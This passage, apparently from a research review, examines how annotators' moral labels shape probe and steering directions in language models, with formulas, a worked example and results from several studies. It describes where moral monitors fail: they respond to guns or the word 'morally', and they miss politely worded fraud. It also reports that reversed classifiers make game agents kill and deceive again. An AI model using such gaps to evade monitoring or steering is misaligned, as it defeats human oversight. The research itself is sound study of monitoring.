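Language may explain some of the regional pattern. All participants reported good English, but those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. It seems unlikely that Nigerians and Ghanaians understood American internet arguments better than Americans did, so some participants may have guessed. The researchers removed the "I do not understand" responses, but any guesses stayed in the data as ratings.

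### Nationality, demographics and values compared

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated how much of the variance in ten sets of labels was due to the text and how much to what was known about the annotator. The table gives their results for the two sets of moral labels, with ratings of offensiveness and votes in a US presidential election for comparison.

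| What people judged | Who answered | Explained by the text | Explained by annotator information | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Social Chemistry situations** | Mostly US crowdworkers | 33.5% | 9.7% | 56.8% |
| **Social Chemistry situations** | Volunteers recruited by Santy and colleagues | 50.8% | 0.5% | 48.7% |
| **Offensiveness of Reddit comments** | US crowdworkers | 29.0% | 2.9% | 68.1% |
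| **2012 presidential vote** | US survey respondents | Not applicable | 71.9% | 28.1% |

Personal information can predict some choices very well, as the election figure shows, although that survey also recorded attitudes and behaviour. For moral labels, basic demographics explain little. The 9.7% for the original workers may be too high because the pool was so small that a combination of age, household and education can identify a single person. An apparent effect of demographics may then be that person's habits. The 0.5% for the volunteers could be too low because much of their personal information was missing, although they were a larger and more varied group.

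All these percentages miss differences that cancel out, because the regressions detect only whether a group's ratings are higher or lower overall. If religious people rate churchgoing higher than others do and swearing lower, their average may be the same as everyone else's. Groups can therefore have quite different morals and still produce a figure near zero. Item-by-item comparisons, like those of Santy and colleagues, can reveal such differences, but they need many more ratings from the smaller groups.

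Asking people about themselves improves predictions of how they will label. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), a study of how individuals rate online comments, reports an average error of 0.88 for a model given only the text. Adding demographics reduced the error to 0.79, and adding survey answers as well reduced it to 0.69, so the survey contained information that the demographics did not. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of attitudes to "cancelling" public figures, found that moral profiles varied widely among people of the same demographic group. Recruiting equal numbers of men and women, or of young and old, therefore does not guarantee a range of moral views.

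Some of the variation between individuals has little to do with their values. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) found that some people who labelled texts with moral foundations consistently preferred to mark a foundation as absent, while others applied moral labels freely. Two people with the same values could still differ in how much evidence they want before applying a label.

On present evidence, individual differences between labellers matter most for a single label, and much of that variation remains unexplained. Nationality and basic demographics usually account for a few per cent of the variation in labels. Labellers' measured values add information, but it is not clear that they explain more than nationality. The best test would measure both values and nationality for the same moral judgements. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) collects suitable data by asking speakers of several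 languages to choose an action in a moral dilemma and then complete questionnaires on their moral and cultural values. It finds that these values differ between languages, which is a first step towards showing how far they explain the choices.

A small national effect can still matter in a large dataset, because averaging many people's answers shrinks their personal differences but not the tendency they share. With the variances that Davani and colleagues report, the national effect would exceed the remaining personal differences once about 14 people had rated each comment. If moral judgements behave similarly, one label in Social Chemistry mostly reflects the worker who supplied it, while an average over hundreds of workers would mostly reflect what American crowdworkers have in common.

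## How labels are turned into a direction

The same labels can produce different directions, depending on the method researchers use. In the formulas below, h is a text's hidden state at one layer, usually at the last token. The label y is 1 if annotators condemned the conduct and 0 if they didn't.

### Computing a direction

If μ₁ is the average hidden state of the condemned texts and μ₀ that of the other texts, the difference of means is:

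v = μ₁ − μ₀

Researchers usually divide v by its length, which leaves only its orientation. Yu and colleagues computed their moral foundation directions this way. For care, μ₁ was the average over vignettes about care, and μ₀ was the average over vignettes about either the other foundations or breaches of social norms. Subtracting the average for the other foundations leaves what distinguishes cruelty from disloyalty or disobedience. If the average for social norm breaches is subtracted instead, the result can also include what cruelty has in common with other wrongs, because those breaches are merely odd.

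The usual linear probe is a logistic regression, in which the predicted probability that annotators condemned a text is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the probe's weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and b is a constant. The penalty is −log p for each condemned text and −log(1 − p) for each other text, so it is large for a confident mistake and almost zero for a confident correct answer. Training reduces the total penalty, and the final w is the direction.

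A hidden state often contains more numbers than the dataset has texts, so many different sets of weights can classify every training text correctly. Each probe in Orion Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* had 2,049 numbers to fit from only 64 texts. Reblitz-Richardson worried that the resulting directions might be noisy, and retrained each probe on 200 random resamples of the text pairs to see how much its direction changed.

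Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that training approaches the maximum-margin direction when the classes can be separated perfectly and there is no penalty on the size of the weights. The boundary for this direction leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Training approaches it very slowly, so a probe whose training stops early may still differ noticeably from it.

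The widest gap depends only on the texts nearest the boundary. If the model places mild wrongs there, a rude remark that annotators narrowly condemned could change the direction, while removing a murder from the dataset could have no effect. A difference of means gives both texts the same weight. The two methods differ less in this respect when there are thousands of dimensions and few texts, because most of the texts may then lie equally close to the boundary.

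Principal component analysis can find a direction without labels. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) put each text into a short prompt, which for morality included an instruction to consider the acceptability of the action. They recorded the model's hidden state at the last token, paired the texts and subtracted one hidden state in each pair from the other. They then scaled every difference d to the same length and looked for the direction along which the differences spread most, which is the vector v of length 1 that maximises the sum of (v·d)² over all pairs.

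They typically used between 5 and 128 pairs. Random pairs often worked, but the method can work better when the two texts differ in the target concept and little else. If one text in each pair describes a theft in a sentence and the other describes an act of kindness over a page, the main direction may measure length rather than morality.

### Monitoring and steering

A moral monitor's score for a new text, along a direction of length 1, is:

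s = v·h

The developer chooses the threshold for raising a flag. Steering changes the hidden state to:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Because v has length 1, the score rises by α, so with α = 3 a hidden state that scored 2 now scores 5. A negative α lowers the score.

This adds the same amount whether the score was high or low. Developers can instead set the score to a chosen target T, using h' = h + (T − v·h)v. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, compared the two methods and found that they produced almost the same behaviour at matched strengths. Setting the score mainly helped keep the output coherent at extreme strengths.

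### Why a good detector can steer badly

Suppose one number in the hidden state, x, rises with both wrongdoing and angry language, and another, z, rises only with angry language. Anger is equally common in condemned and acceptable texts. The best detector of wrongdoing is x − z, because the subtraction cancels the anger, so its direction is (1, −1). The difference of means is (1, 0), because only x differs on average between the two groups. A developer who steers along (1, −1) would change z as much as x, even though z has nothing to do with wrongdoing.

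Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a series of directions between these two extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The matrix Σ describes how the numbers in the hidden state vary together among texts with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ makes Σ negligible and gives the difference of means. As λ shrinks, the formula cancels more of the variation unrelated to the label, as x − z does.

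Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Steering a model more strongly changes more of its behaviour overall, so they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

The best detectors gave a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. Steering worked better towards the difference-of-means end of the series. On truthfulness, the direction from about the best setting for detection had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. It pointed well away from the difference of means, and the researchers could steer only slightly harder to compensate before reaching their cap on side effects.

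The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two steered 27–56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering, that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. For every model and concept, though, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best detectors were.

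Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that directions that classify statements about equally well can differ greatly in how well they steer a model. They computed directions from true and false statements about cities, then used them to make a model treat false Spanish translations as true. A score of 0 means the direction had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic probe's direction scored 0.13, although both classified the translations about equally well. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were almost the same, at 0.58 and 0.55.

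Marks and Tegmark also found a direction that steered the smaller model well, scoring 0.70, even though it was generally poor at detecting truth. It came from nonsense texts with likely or unlikely endings. They could not fully explain the result, but suggest that likely and true endings largely coincided in the translations they used for the test.

None of these experiments used moral labels. The closest evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, who computed directions from the pleasantness rankings in ETHICS. Logistic regression predicted the rankings best, but steering along its direction barely changed what the model wrote. The difference of means performed best overall in tests of detection, steering and removal.

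Probes sometimes steer well. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, an average of four logistic probes reached 0.530 on the study's measure of steering success. A difference of means adjusted for covariance separated the classes best but reached only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Accuracy on labelled texts is therefore a poor way to choose a steering vector.

Consistency between the examples seems to be a better guide. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets, each with 250 pairs of prompts for computing a vector. Steering worked better when the differences within the pairs pointed in similar directions. In a moral dataset that mixes cruelty, queue-jumping and blasphemy, the differences could easily point in many directions, even if every annotator agreed on every label.

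A developer who builds both a monitor and a steering vector from the same labels may therefore need two directions, and one of them could barely reflect the annotators' views even if the other does.

### Where the annotators enter the formula

For a difference of means, it is possible to work out exactly how each group of annotators affects the direction. Let p be the share of texts that are condemned, and μ the average hidden state over all texts, so μ = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀. The covariance of h and y measures how each number in the hidden state rises and falls with the label. It equals the average of h times y, minus the average of h times the average of y. Since y is 0 for every text that isn't condemned, this becomes:

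Cov(h, y) = pμ₁ − pμ = p(μ₁ − μ) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The variance of a yes-or-no label is p(1 − p), so:

μ₁ − μ₀ = Cov(h, y) / Var(y)

Dividing by the variance changes the length of the direction but not its orientation, which depends entirely on the covariance. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from hidden states, uses the same relationship to prove, more generally, that if the covariance is zero, the two averages are equal and no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess. No linear probe can therefore detect an opinion that has no covariance with the hidden states, however many annotators hold it.

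Covariances add up. Suppose group A makes up a share a of the annotators and group B a share b, everyone labels every text, and researchers record the average rating y = a·y_A + b·y_B. Then:

Cov(h, y) = a·Cov(h, y_A) + b·Cov(h, y_B)

Each group adds its covariance in proportion to its size. That covariance is the group's difference of means multiplied by the variance of its labels, so groups that condemn almost everything or almost nothing have less influence for their size. The variance is 0.25 for a group that condemns half the texts and 0.09 for one that condemns a tenth.

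A difference of means requires two classes of text, which average ratings don't provide. Researchers can instead use the covariance between the ratings and the hidden states. They multiply each hidden state by its rating minus the overall average rating, then average the results.

This sum does not hold under a majority vote, which rounds each average to 0 or 1. A minority then affects the label only if it changes the result of the vote. A group that makes up 20% of the annotators can do that when the others are closely split, but not when they all agree.

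By the same algebra, careless annotators affect the covariance differently from annotators who disagree. If each label is flipped at random with probability q, regardless of the text, the covariance shrinks to (1 − 2q) times its original size. With 10% of labels flipped, it keeps 80% of its length and points the same way. If a group consistently condemns disrespect, its labels add another term to the covariance and change its direction.

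*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) shows that, with labels written as +1 and −1, the solution for this kind of classifier is proportional to the average of the texts' representations, each multiplied by its label. One wrong label therefore changes only one term in that average.

Experiments with language models fit the prediction about random errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) corrupted the labels used to compute steering vectors for three models and found that steering worked less well, although the vector's angle barely changed. A developer could largely correct for this by adjusting the steering strength. Random mistakes are therefore a weak reason to apply a consensus filter before computing a difference of means, at least when there are enough texts for the errors to average out.

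### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a hidden state has two values, one for harm and one for disrespect to authority, and there are four equally common kinds of text. Group A, 80% of the annotators, condemns only harm, while Group B, the other 20%, also condemns disrespect.

| Text | Harm, disrespect | Group A | Group B | Majority | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
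| **A man waters his plants** | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A man trips a stranger** | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **A pupil ignores the head teacher's greeting** | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **A soldier punches an officer** | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The texts that group A condemns average (1, 0.5) and the others average (0, 0.5), so A's direction is (1, 0), which is harm alone. Group B condemns three texts, which average (2/3, 2/3), and accepts only (0, 0), so its direction is (2/3, 2/3), which weights harm and disrespect equally.

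Researchers who pool the two groups could get any of these directions:

| Labels | Method | Direction (harm, disrespect) | Angle from harm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority vote** | Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° |
| **Average ratings** | Covariance | (0.225, 0.025) | 6° |
| **Disputed text dropped** | Difference of means | (1, 0.5) | 27° |
| **Disputed text dropped** | Maximum-margin probe | (1, 0) | 0° |

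The majority vote reproduces group A's labels on every text, so group B's labels have no effect. With average ratings, A's covariance is (0.25, 0) and B's is (0.125, 0.125). Weighting them by 0.8 and 0.2 gives (0.225, 0.025), so disrespect has one-ninth the weight of harm.

If the disputed text is dropped, the difference of means gives disrespect half the weight of harm. This matches neither group's view, even though both groups agree on the three texts that remain. The only disrespectful text left is also harmful, so disrespect is now associated with wrongdoing. A monitor using this direction would score the pupil's silence at 0.5 and tripping a stranger at 1, although 80% of annotators saw nothing wrong with the silence.

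The maximum-margin probe gives (1, 0) on the same three texts, because separating them by harm alone leaves the widest gap. This matches group A's direction, but the probe can't have learned it from A's opinions, since both groups gave these texts the same labels. The filter removed the only text that could distinguish the two groups' views, so which group's direction the probe matches depends on the choice of method.

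Sadeghi and Becker's formula gives directions between these two. For example, if λ equals the average variance within each class, the direction is proportional to (1, 0.17).

Real filters are often less strict. The four-out-of-five rule that Hendrycks and colleagues used for much of ETHICS would keep about three-quarters of texts like the one about the pupil, nearly all with group A's label. The difference of means would then be roughly (1, 0.08). But the same distortion can arise without a filter if the texts' writers rarely think of disrespect that harms nobody.

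### Directions fitted to labels

Annotators influence a direction most when researchers fit it to the annotators' labels. Annotators may also supply the texts, and their disagreements can determine which texts researchers keep.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate candidate sentences, their moral foundation tags and matched neutral sentences from handwritten examples. A direction fitted to these tags can reflect how Claude applies labels such as loyalty and sanctity. People's judgements enter mainly through the handwritten examples and Claude's training.

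Labels can also coincide with something the model already computes, such as the probability it gives each answer. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a study of directions for correctness, social bias and safety in four models. Probes and steering vectors worked as intended when the labelled answer was also the more probable one. Their effects weakened as the answers' probabilities moved closer together, and could reverse when the label and the probabilities conflicted.

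In one experiment, the team trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which one the model assigned a higher probability. The probes still tended to pick out correct answers to new questions, although none of the training labels marked an answer as correct. If moral directions behave similarly, a direction fitted to annotators' verdicts could partly measure which answer the model expects. The annotators would then appear to have influenced the direction whenever their verdicts matched the model's expected answer.

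### Directions from texts without their labels

Zou and colleagues took everyday scenarios from ETHICS, ignored the labels and applied principal component analysis. They consider it an advantage that unlabelled texts avoid "annotation bias". Without labels, annotators can't directly shift the direction towards harm or disrespect.

Labels still determine the direction's sign, because the differences between texts spread equally along v and −v and the analysis can't show which end represents moral wrongness. In an appendix, Zou and colleagues say they choose the sign by comparing the scores with binary labels. They also used labelled examples to choose the best layer in some of their other experiments.

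The choice of sign depends very little on the annotators' judgements. The resulting morality direction matched 85% of the labels. If new annotators disagreed with a fifth of those labels, the direction would still match at least 65% of the new ones, which is more than half, so the sign would stay the same. A minority's opinions therefore have almost no chance of affecting the sign.

The texts themselves have more influence. ETHICS workers decided which wrongs to write about, and the consensus filter removed scenarios on which they disagreed. In the worked example, the four original texts vary equally in every direction, so principal component analysis finds no main direction. Once the filter removes the text about the pupil's silence, the main direction is (1, 1), which is group B's orientation. Researchers could therefore hide every label and still get a direction produced by the annotators'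 disagreement.

The prompt also affects the direction. Zou and colleagues found that the accuracy of their pleasantness direction fell sharply when they gave the model the scenarios without a question about happiness. Even with the same texts, asking about "acceptability" could likewise highlight different features from asking about cruelty or sin.

### Directions from prompts alone

A researcher can also find a moral direction without a moral dataset. Zou and colleagues wrote a pair of prompts that told a model to act as a highly moral or a highly immoral person, then compared the model's hidden states under the two. When extracting such behaviours, they accompanied the prompts with ordinary instructions by default. For pleasantness, they simply subtracted the hidden state for "Hate" from the one for "Love". The resulting direction worked well for both detection and steering.

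Researchers compute these directions without using labels from a moral dataset. The meaning of "moral" comes from the model's training, and the researchers choose the words that bring it out. People who rated the model's answers during later training may have influenced that meaning, but researchers can't trace it to particular labels as they can with ETHICS.

A direction also may not do what the words in the prompt suggest. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) warns that a vector named after one ethical theory may produce ethical reasoning in general. It notes that Shi attributed changes in a model's verdicts to a direction separating questions about rules from questions about consequences, without testing a competing direction as a control.

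Even when a vector is made without moral labels, annotators and questionnaire writers can influence the choice of layer and steering strength, or the test of whether steering worked. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) compares such a vector, made from contrasting prompts, with a simple persona description, and measures the effects of both with a Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Whether the vector counts as having increased loyalty therefore depends on the items that psychologists chose to represent loyalty.

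## What moral monitors and steering vectors respond to

A direction computed from texts labelled "wrong" may respond to violence, strong emotion or words such as "cheat" and "betray" rather than to wrongness. If a developer built a monitor on a direction that responds to violence, it would flag a war memoir and miss a politely worded fraud.

### A monitor that noticed guns

Zou and colleagues, who computed a morality direction from ETHICS scenarios in 2023, also built an immorality monitor that scored a chat model's replies word by word. The score rose when a reply turned to threats or violence, but also at the words "use the gun" when the use was harmless. Guns probably appear more often in stories about crime than in stories about kindness, so a monitor could often distinguish the two by detecting mentions of guns alone.

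To control the models' behaviour, they used their pair of moral and immoral prompts with general instructions rather than with morally labelled examples. They trained a small set of extra weights to push each model's hidden states in the moral direction, then had the models play MACHIAVELLI, the text-based games that GPT-4 had labelled.

On the benchmark's immorality scale, a player who picks actions at random scores 100 on average. The control lowered the scores slightly, from 100.2 to 93.5 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 96.6 to 92.4 for one with 13 billion. The control came from prompts, so the improvement suggests that the models' own representation of moral behaviour overlaps with GPT-4's labels. It is not evidence that a direction fitted to crowdworkers' labels would have worked.

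### The artificial conscience

Crowdworkers' labels had already influenced game-playing agents by then. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave such agents an "artificial conscience", a text classifier trained on everyday scenarios from ETHICS. The agents learned by trial and error which actions earned points, and kept an estimate Q(s, a) of how much each action a was worth in each scene s. The conscience lowered that estimate for actions it scored as wrong:

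Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ, if f(s, a) > γ

Here f is the classifier's score, γ is the threshold for counting an action as wrong, and λ is the penalty. Suppose an agent values stealing a lamp at 8 and leaving it at 5. It leaves the lamp if the penalty is 10 but still steals it if the penalty is 2. The ETHICS workers' judgements therefore affect which actions count as wrong, but the researchers decide how much this changes the agent's choices when they set the penalty.

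Researchers later adapted the conscience to MACHIAVELLI, where it gives separate scores for immorality, power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being. ETHICS has no labels for power-seeking, so this version needed other training data. It acts while the agent is learning, so changing what it penalises means retraining the agent.

### Changing an agent's choices without retraining it

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, propose a method that leaves a trained agent as it is and adjusts its choices during play. They call it test-time policy shaping. A separate classifier for each kind of misconduct rates the available actions, and its preferences are mixed with the agent's own:

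π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

The result π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and α sets the classifier's influence. If the agent gives attacking a guard a probability of 90% and the classifier gives it 10%, α = 0.5 makes the chance of an attack 50%.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained the classifiers on labelled scenes from MACHIAVELLI, leaving out scenes without a consensus label. They attribute the labels to crowdworkers and experts rather than to GPT-4. They tested on ten other games, training a separate agent on each. The table gives average results. Points are shown as a percentage of those available, and lower is better in the last two columns.

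| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random choice** | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Trained only to win points** | 29.7 | 162.1 | 163.7 |
| **Trained with artificial conscience** | 27.7 | 105.7 | 106.3 |
| **Policy shaping, α = 0.5** | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| **Policy shaping, α = 1** | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| **Language model told to be ethical** | 12.4 | 97.0 | 99.4 |

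Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method produces more ethical behaviour than the artificial conscience. These totals support that conclusion, but with α = 0.5 their agent commits only about 5% fewer violations than the agent with a conscience, and it scores 44% fewer points. With α = 1, it plays no better than chance. The artificial conscience removes most of the extra misconduct that comes from training for points, and lowers the score by only about 7%.

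Policy shaping is more useful when it targets one kind of wrong. When the classifier for killing had full control, the agent killed half as often as a random player, while the agent with a conscience killed about as often as one. But agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to murder in these games. Someone therefore has to decide how many lies to accept to prevent one killing, because the labels for each wrong don't specify this.

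The same method can make an agent behave worse. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the classifiers' preferences, agents trained with an artificial conscience went back to killing and deceiving almost as much as agents trained only to score points.

These classifiers would also make poor alarms on their own. Their accuracy averaged about 89% and they caught about 90% of the misconduct, but some kinds of misconduct are very rare. For killing, there were roughly 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. A classifier that caught 90% of the killings and wrongly flagged 11% of the other actions would raise 90 correct alarms and about 2,200 false ones. Such errors matter less in policy shaping than in a filter, because policy shaping only has to rank the few actions available at one moment.

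### One mechanism for theft and bad manners

A text classifier's mistakes are visible in its output, but it is harder to tell what a direction or component inside a language model responds to. Liga and colleagues ask whether the parts of a model that produce moral verdicts respond to moral content, to judgements by any standard, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt. They use the 227 phrase pairs that passed their consensus filter to separate these possibilities.

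| Standard | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral** | Comforting or mocking a crying child | 80 |
| **Prudence** | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip | 37 |
| **Etiquette** | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party | 22 |
| **Aesthetics** | Trimming or hacking a mansion's hedges | 24 |
| **Evidence** | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic | 24 |
| **No conduct judged** | A harvest after steady rain or severe drought | 40 |

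Annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 out of 3, compared with 0.2 for the pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. The researchers added either "is morally" or "is" to the end of each phrase and ran the result through 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much more probability each model gave to words such as "acceptable" and "good" than to words such as "wrong" and "bad".

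They then looked at attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. While a model processed "mocking a crying child", they replaced one head's output with its output for "comforting a crying child". If this made the verdict more favourable, that head helped to produce the verdict. In each model, they had already used a different set of moral pairs to pick out ten heads that seemed specialised for morality.

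On the new pairs, the ten heads were no longer specialised for moral judgements. When the prompt contained "morally", they accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. Disabling the heads removed about 23% of a model's preference for the better version of a moral pair, and 28% for pairs about other norms.

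The heads respond even when there is no conduct to judge. When the prompt ended in "is", they accounted for as large a share of the effect on pairs such as winning or losing a raffle as on pairs about norms. Liga and colleagues describe them as part of a general evaluation circuit.

This circuit also affects ratings of ETHICS scenarios. The researchers used 400 short scenarios, half labelled acceptable ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half unacceptable ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms"). All 14 models tended to rate the acceptable ones more favourably. Disabling the ten heads removed 37–39% of the difference between the two groups, compared with 1–3% for ten heads chosen at random. High agreement with ETHICS labels is therefore weak evidence of anything specifically moral inside a model, because a general distinction between good and bad would separate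 many of the same scenarios.

In the most direct result for steering vectors, Liga and colleagues used a difference of means to compute one direction from moral pairs and another from pairs about non-moral norms. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.72 and 0.94. Adding the non-moral direction to a model's hidden states made verdicts on moral conduct more favourable too, in all 14 models. A developer could apparently build much of a "morality" vector from opinions about non-moral matters such as tents, hedges and party manners.

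These results apply to verdicts expressed in words. When the models chose between two options labelled A and B, only about half of them were affected more by disabling the ten heads than by disabling any of the random sets. A model may therefore use partly different mechanisms to judge a theft and to decide whether to commit one. If so, a monitor tested on verdicts could miss problems when the model acts.

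### Features that follow the word "morally"

Researchers also search for moral content with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few items, called features, from a long list. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as a language or a topic, so developers could use them as ready-made monitors.

Liga and colleagues examined 14 of these lists, covering seven of their models, and found features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. These features depended mostly on the prompt's last word. On phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", they were 70–99% as active as on moral phrases with the same ending. When prompts about moral conduct ended in "is", the features' activity fell to 1–33% of its earlier level.

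Changing the last word had a graded effect in most of the lists. "Ethically" produced about four-fifths of the activity of "morally", "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" had almost no effect, so the features respond mainly to the word at the position where researchers read them. A monitor built on these features could flag a philosophy essay but miss a theft described without moral words.

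This is partly a weakness of the autoencoders. They reconstructed each hidden state fairly well but captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair. They may therefore have missed features that track moral content.

The models do register which standard applies, but this information contributes little to their verdicts. When asked to complete sentences such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is a matter of", they gave the annotators' category the highest probability among the five standards 81–92% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In the eight smaller models, the researchers removed or replaced the direction associated with moral words while the model judged a pair. This weakened the moral verdict by 2–11% in seven of the eight, and affected other verdicts less or not at all.

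### Separate directions for the moral foundations

Yu and colleagues found separate foundation directions, which seem to support a different conclusion. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The directions were already present in the seven models that had only been pretrained, and later training strengthened some and weakened others.

Despite this separation, one text's score does not reliably identify its foundation. In those seven models, Yu and colleagues found that the scores of texts labelled with a foundation differed from those of a social-norm baseline by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, at the layer where the difference was greatest. If the scores follow bell curves of similar width, a random text labelled with the foundation would outscore a random baseline text only about 55–69% of the time. This is enough to show that the model represents the distinction, but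 a monitor that relied on it would misclassify many texts.

These directions seem to partly track subject matter, judging by the sparse features most closely aligned with them. Yu and colleagues list authority features that respond to company hierarchies, polite expert answers and job titles containing "assistant". One fairness feature responds to the grading of scientific evidence. Some care features fit the usual meaning of the word better, responding to descriptions of suffering and atrocities. The model could respond in all these ways without detecting that somebody has done wrong. For example, a company handbook could score highly for authority even if it describes no disobedience.

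Steering shows that the directions affect models' answers as well as correlating with topics. Yu and colleagues steered the models along each direction and gave them a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the intended foundation rose steadily as they increased the steering strength and fell when they reversed the direction. Steering along the ten most aligned features usually had a larger effect. But the questionnaire covers the same subjects as the vignettes that produced the directions, so some of the change could come from greater attention to those subjects.

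*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* also finds separate directions for six foundations, in three smaller models, but emphasises what the directions share. In the main model, the average cosine between the directions for two foundations was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six unrelated concepts such as verb tense and formality. The moral directions therefore have a common component, which could represent moral content in general.

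The shared component could also represent emotion, since sentences about betrayal are more upsetting than the neutral sentences paired with them. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not testing this. The component's size also depends on the choice of neutral sentences. When the probes for non-moral concepts all used the same neutral sentences, instead of sentences matched to each concept, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral probes. Researchers can therefore produce a large "shared component" without any moral content.

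The dataset also affects the direction. Reblitz-Richardson computed each foundation's direction from a second dataset, the Moral Foundations Vignettes. The cosine between a foundation's two directions was 0.07 for authority, and the highest was 0.21, for liberty. Directions for different foundations within the original dataset had an average cosine of about 0.41 by the same method. The original dataset's direction for care was therefore more similar to its directions for other foundations than to the vignettes' direction for care.

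Part of that gap is noise, because the second set had only five vignettes per foundation. Another part arises because directions within a dataset share the same neutral texts. Even so, two developers may publish very different vectors as the "care direction" for the same model.

### Where the studies conflict

Liga and colleagues find one mechanism for all kinds of norms, while Yu and colleagues find moral foundations that differ from one another and from social norms. The choice of models can't explain this difference, because six models appear in both studies. Most of it comes from what each study subtracts.

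Liga and colleagues compare a better act with a worse one on the same subject, such as comforting and mocking a child, so the two differ in whether they are good or bad. Yu and colleagues compare violations on different subjects, such as mocking an amputee and disobeying a teacher, so these differ mainly in subject. A model can easily have one general direction for good and bad and many directions for what a text is about.

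The findings themselves are therefore compatible, as Liga and colleagues note. The researchers can also read the standard that applies to a pair from the model's hidden states. A simple classifier identified the standard 83% of the time from the outputs of their ten attention heads. It did equally well with ten random heads, which suggests that this information is widely available in the model.

The main disagreement is over whether separable directions support Moral Foundations Theory, as Yu and colleagues believe. Etiquette, aesthetics and prudence are separable too, and nobody takes that as evidence that they are moral foundations. Another reason for caution is that, in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, an algorithm grouped moral sentences by their hidden states without using the labels, and the groups had almost nothing to do with the six foundations.

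Liga and colleagues also provide a test that could separate topic from standard. In each of their "twin" pairs, one act endangers someone else and the other endangers only the person acting, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. A classifier trained on their main pairs identified the moral member of a twin pair 90% of the time, so the models' representation of what counts as moral reflects more than topic. Scoring the same twin pairs along the care direction from Yu and colleagues would show how far that direction also reflects more than topic.

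The examples a developer compares should depend on the task. A monitor for wrongdoing needs examples of better and worse conduct on the same subjects, while a monitor for discussions of loyalty needs some examples about loyalty and some about other subjects. A direction made for one task could perform badly at the other even if every label were correct.

### What else changes when a model is steered

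Moral views tend to come with other opinions. People who give more weight to authority are, on average, more conservative, so steering a model towards care and away from authority might also make it more liberal. Yu and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average hidden state for authority vignettes from the average for care vignettes and steering models along the difference. They then gave the models a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, and asked them to rate themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative.

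Steering towards care should raise values such as benevolence and lower values such as conformity and tradition. The answers moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 combinations of model and value measure, or 76%. These tests were not independent, because two of the six measures are averages that include the others. The changes were also small, since none of these scores would change by more than about a quarter of a point at the greatest strength tested.

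The evidence that steering shifts political ideology as the theory predicts is weaker than the paper's main text suggests. Only four of the 14 models became more liberal when steered towards care, while six moved slightly the other way and four hardly moved. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is a noisy measure, and that later training teaches models to avoid stating a political position. Both explanations are plausible, but the second cannot account for four of the six models that moved the wrong way, because they had only been pretrained, as had three of the four that moved as predicted.

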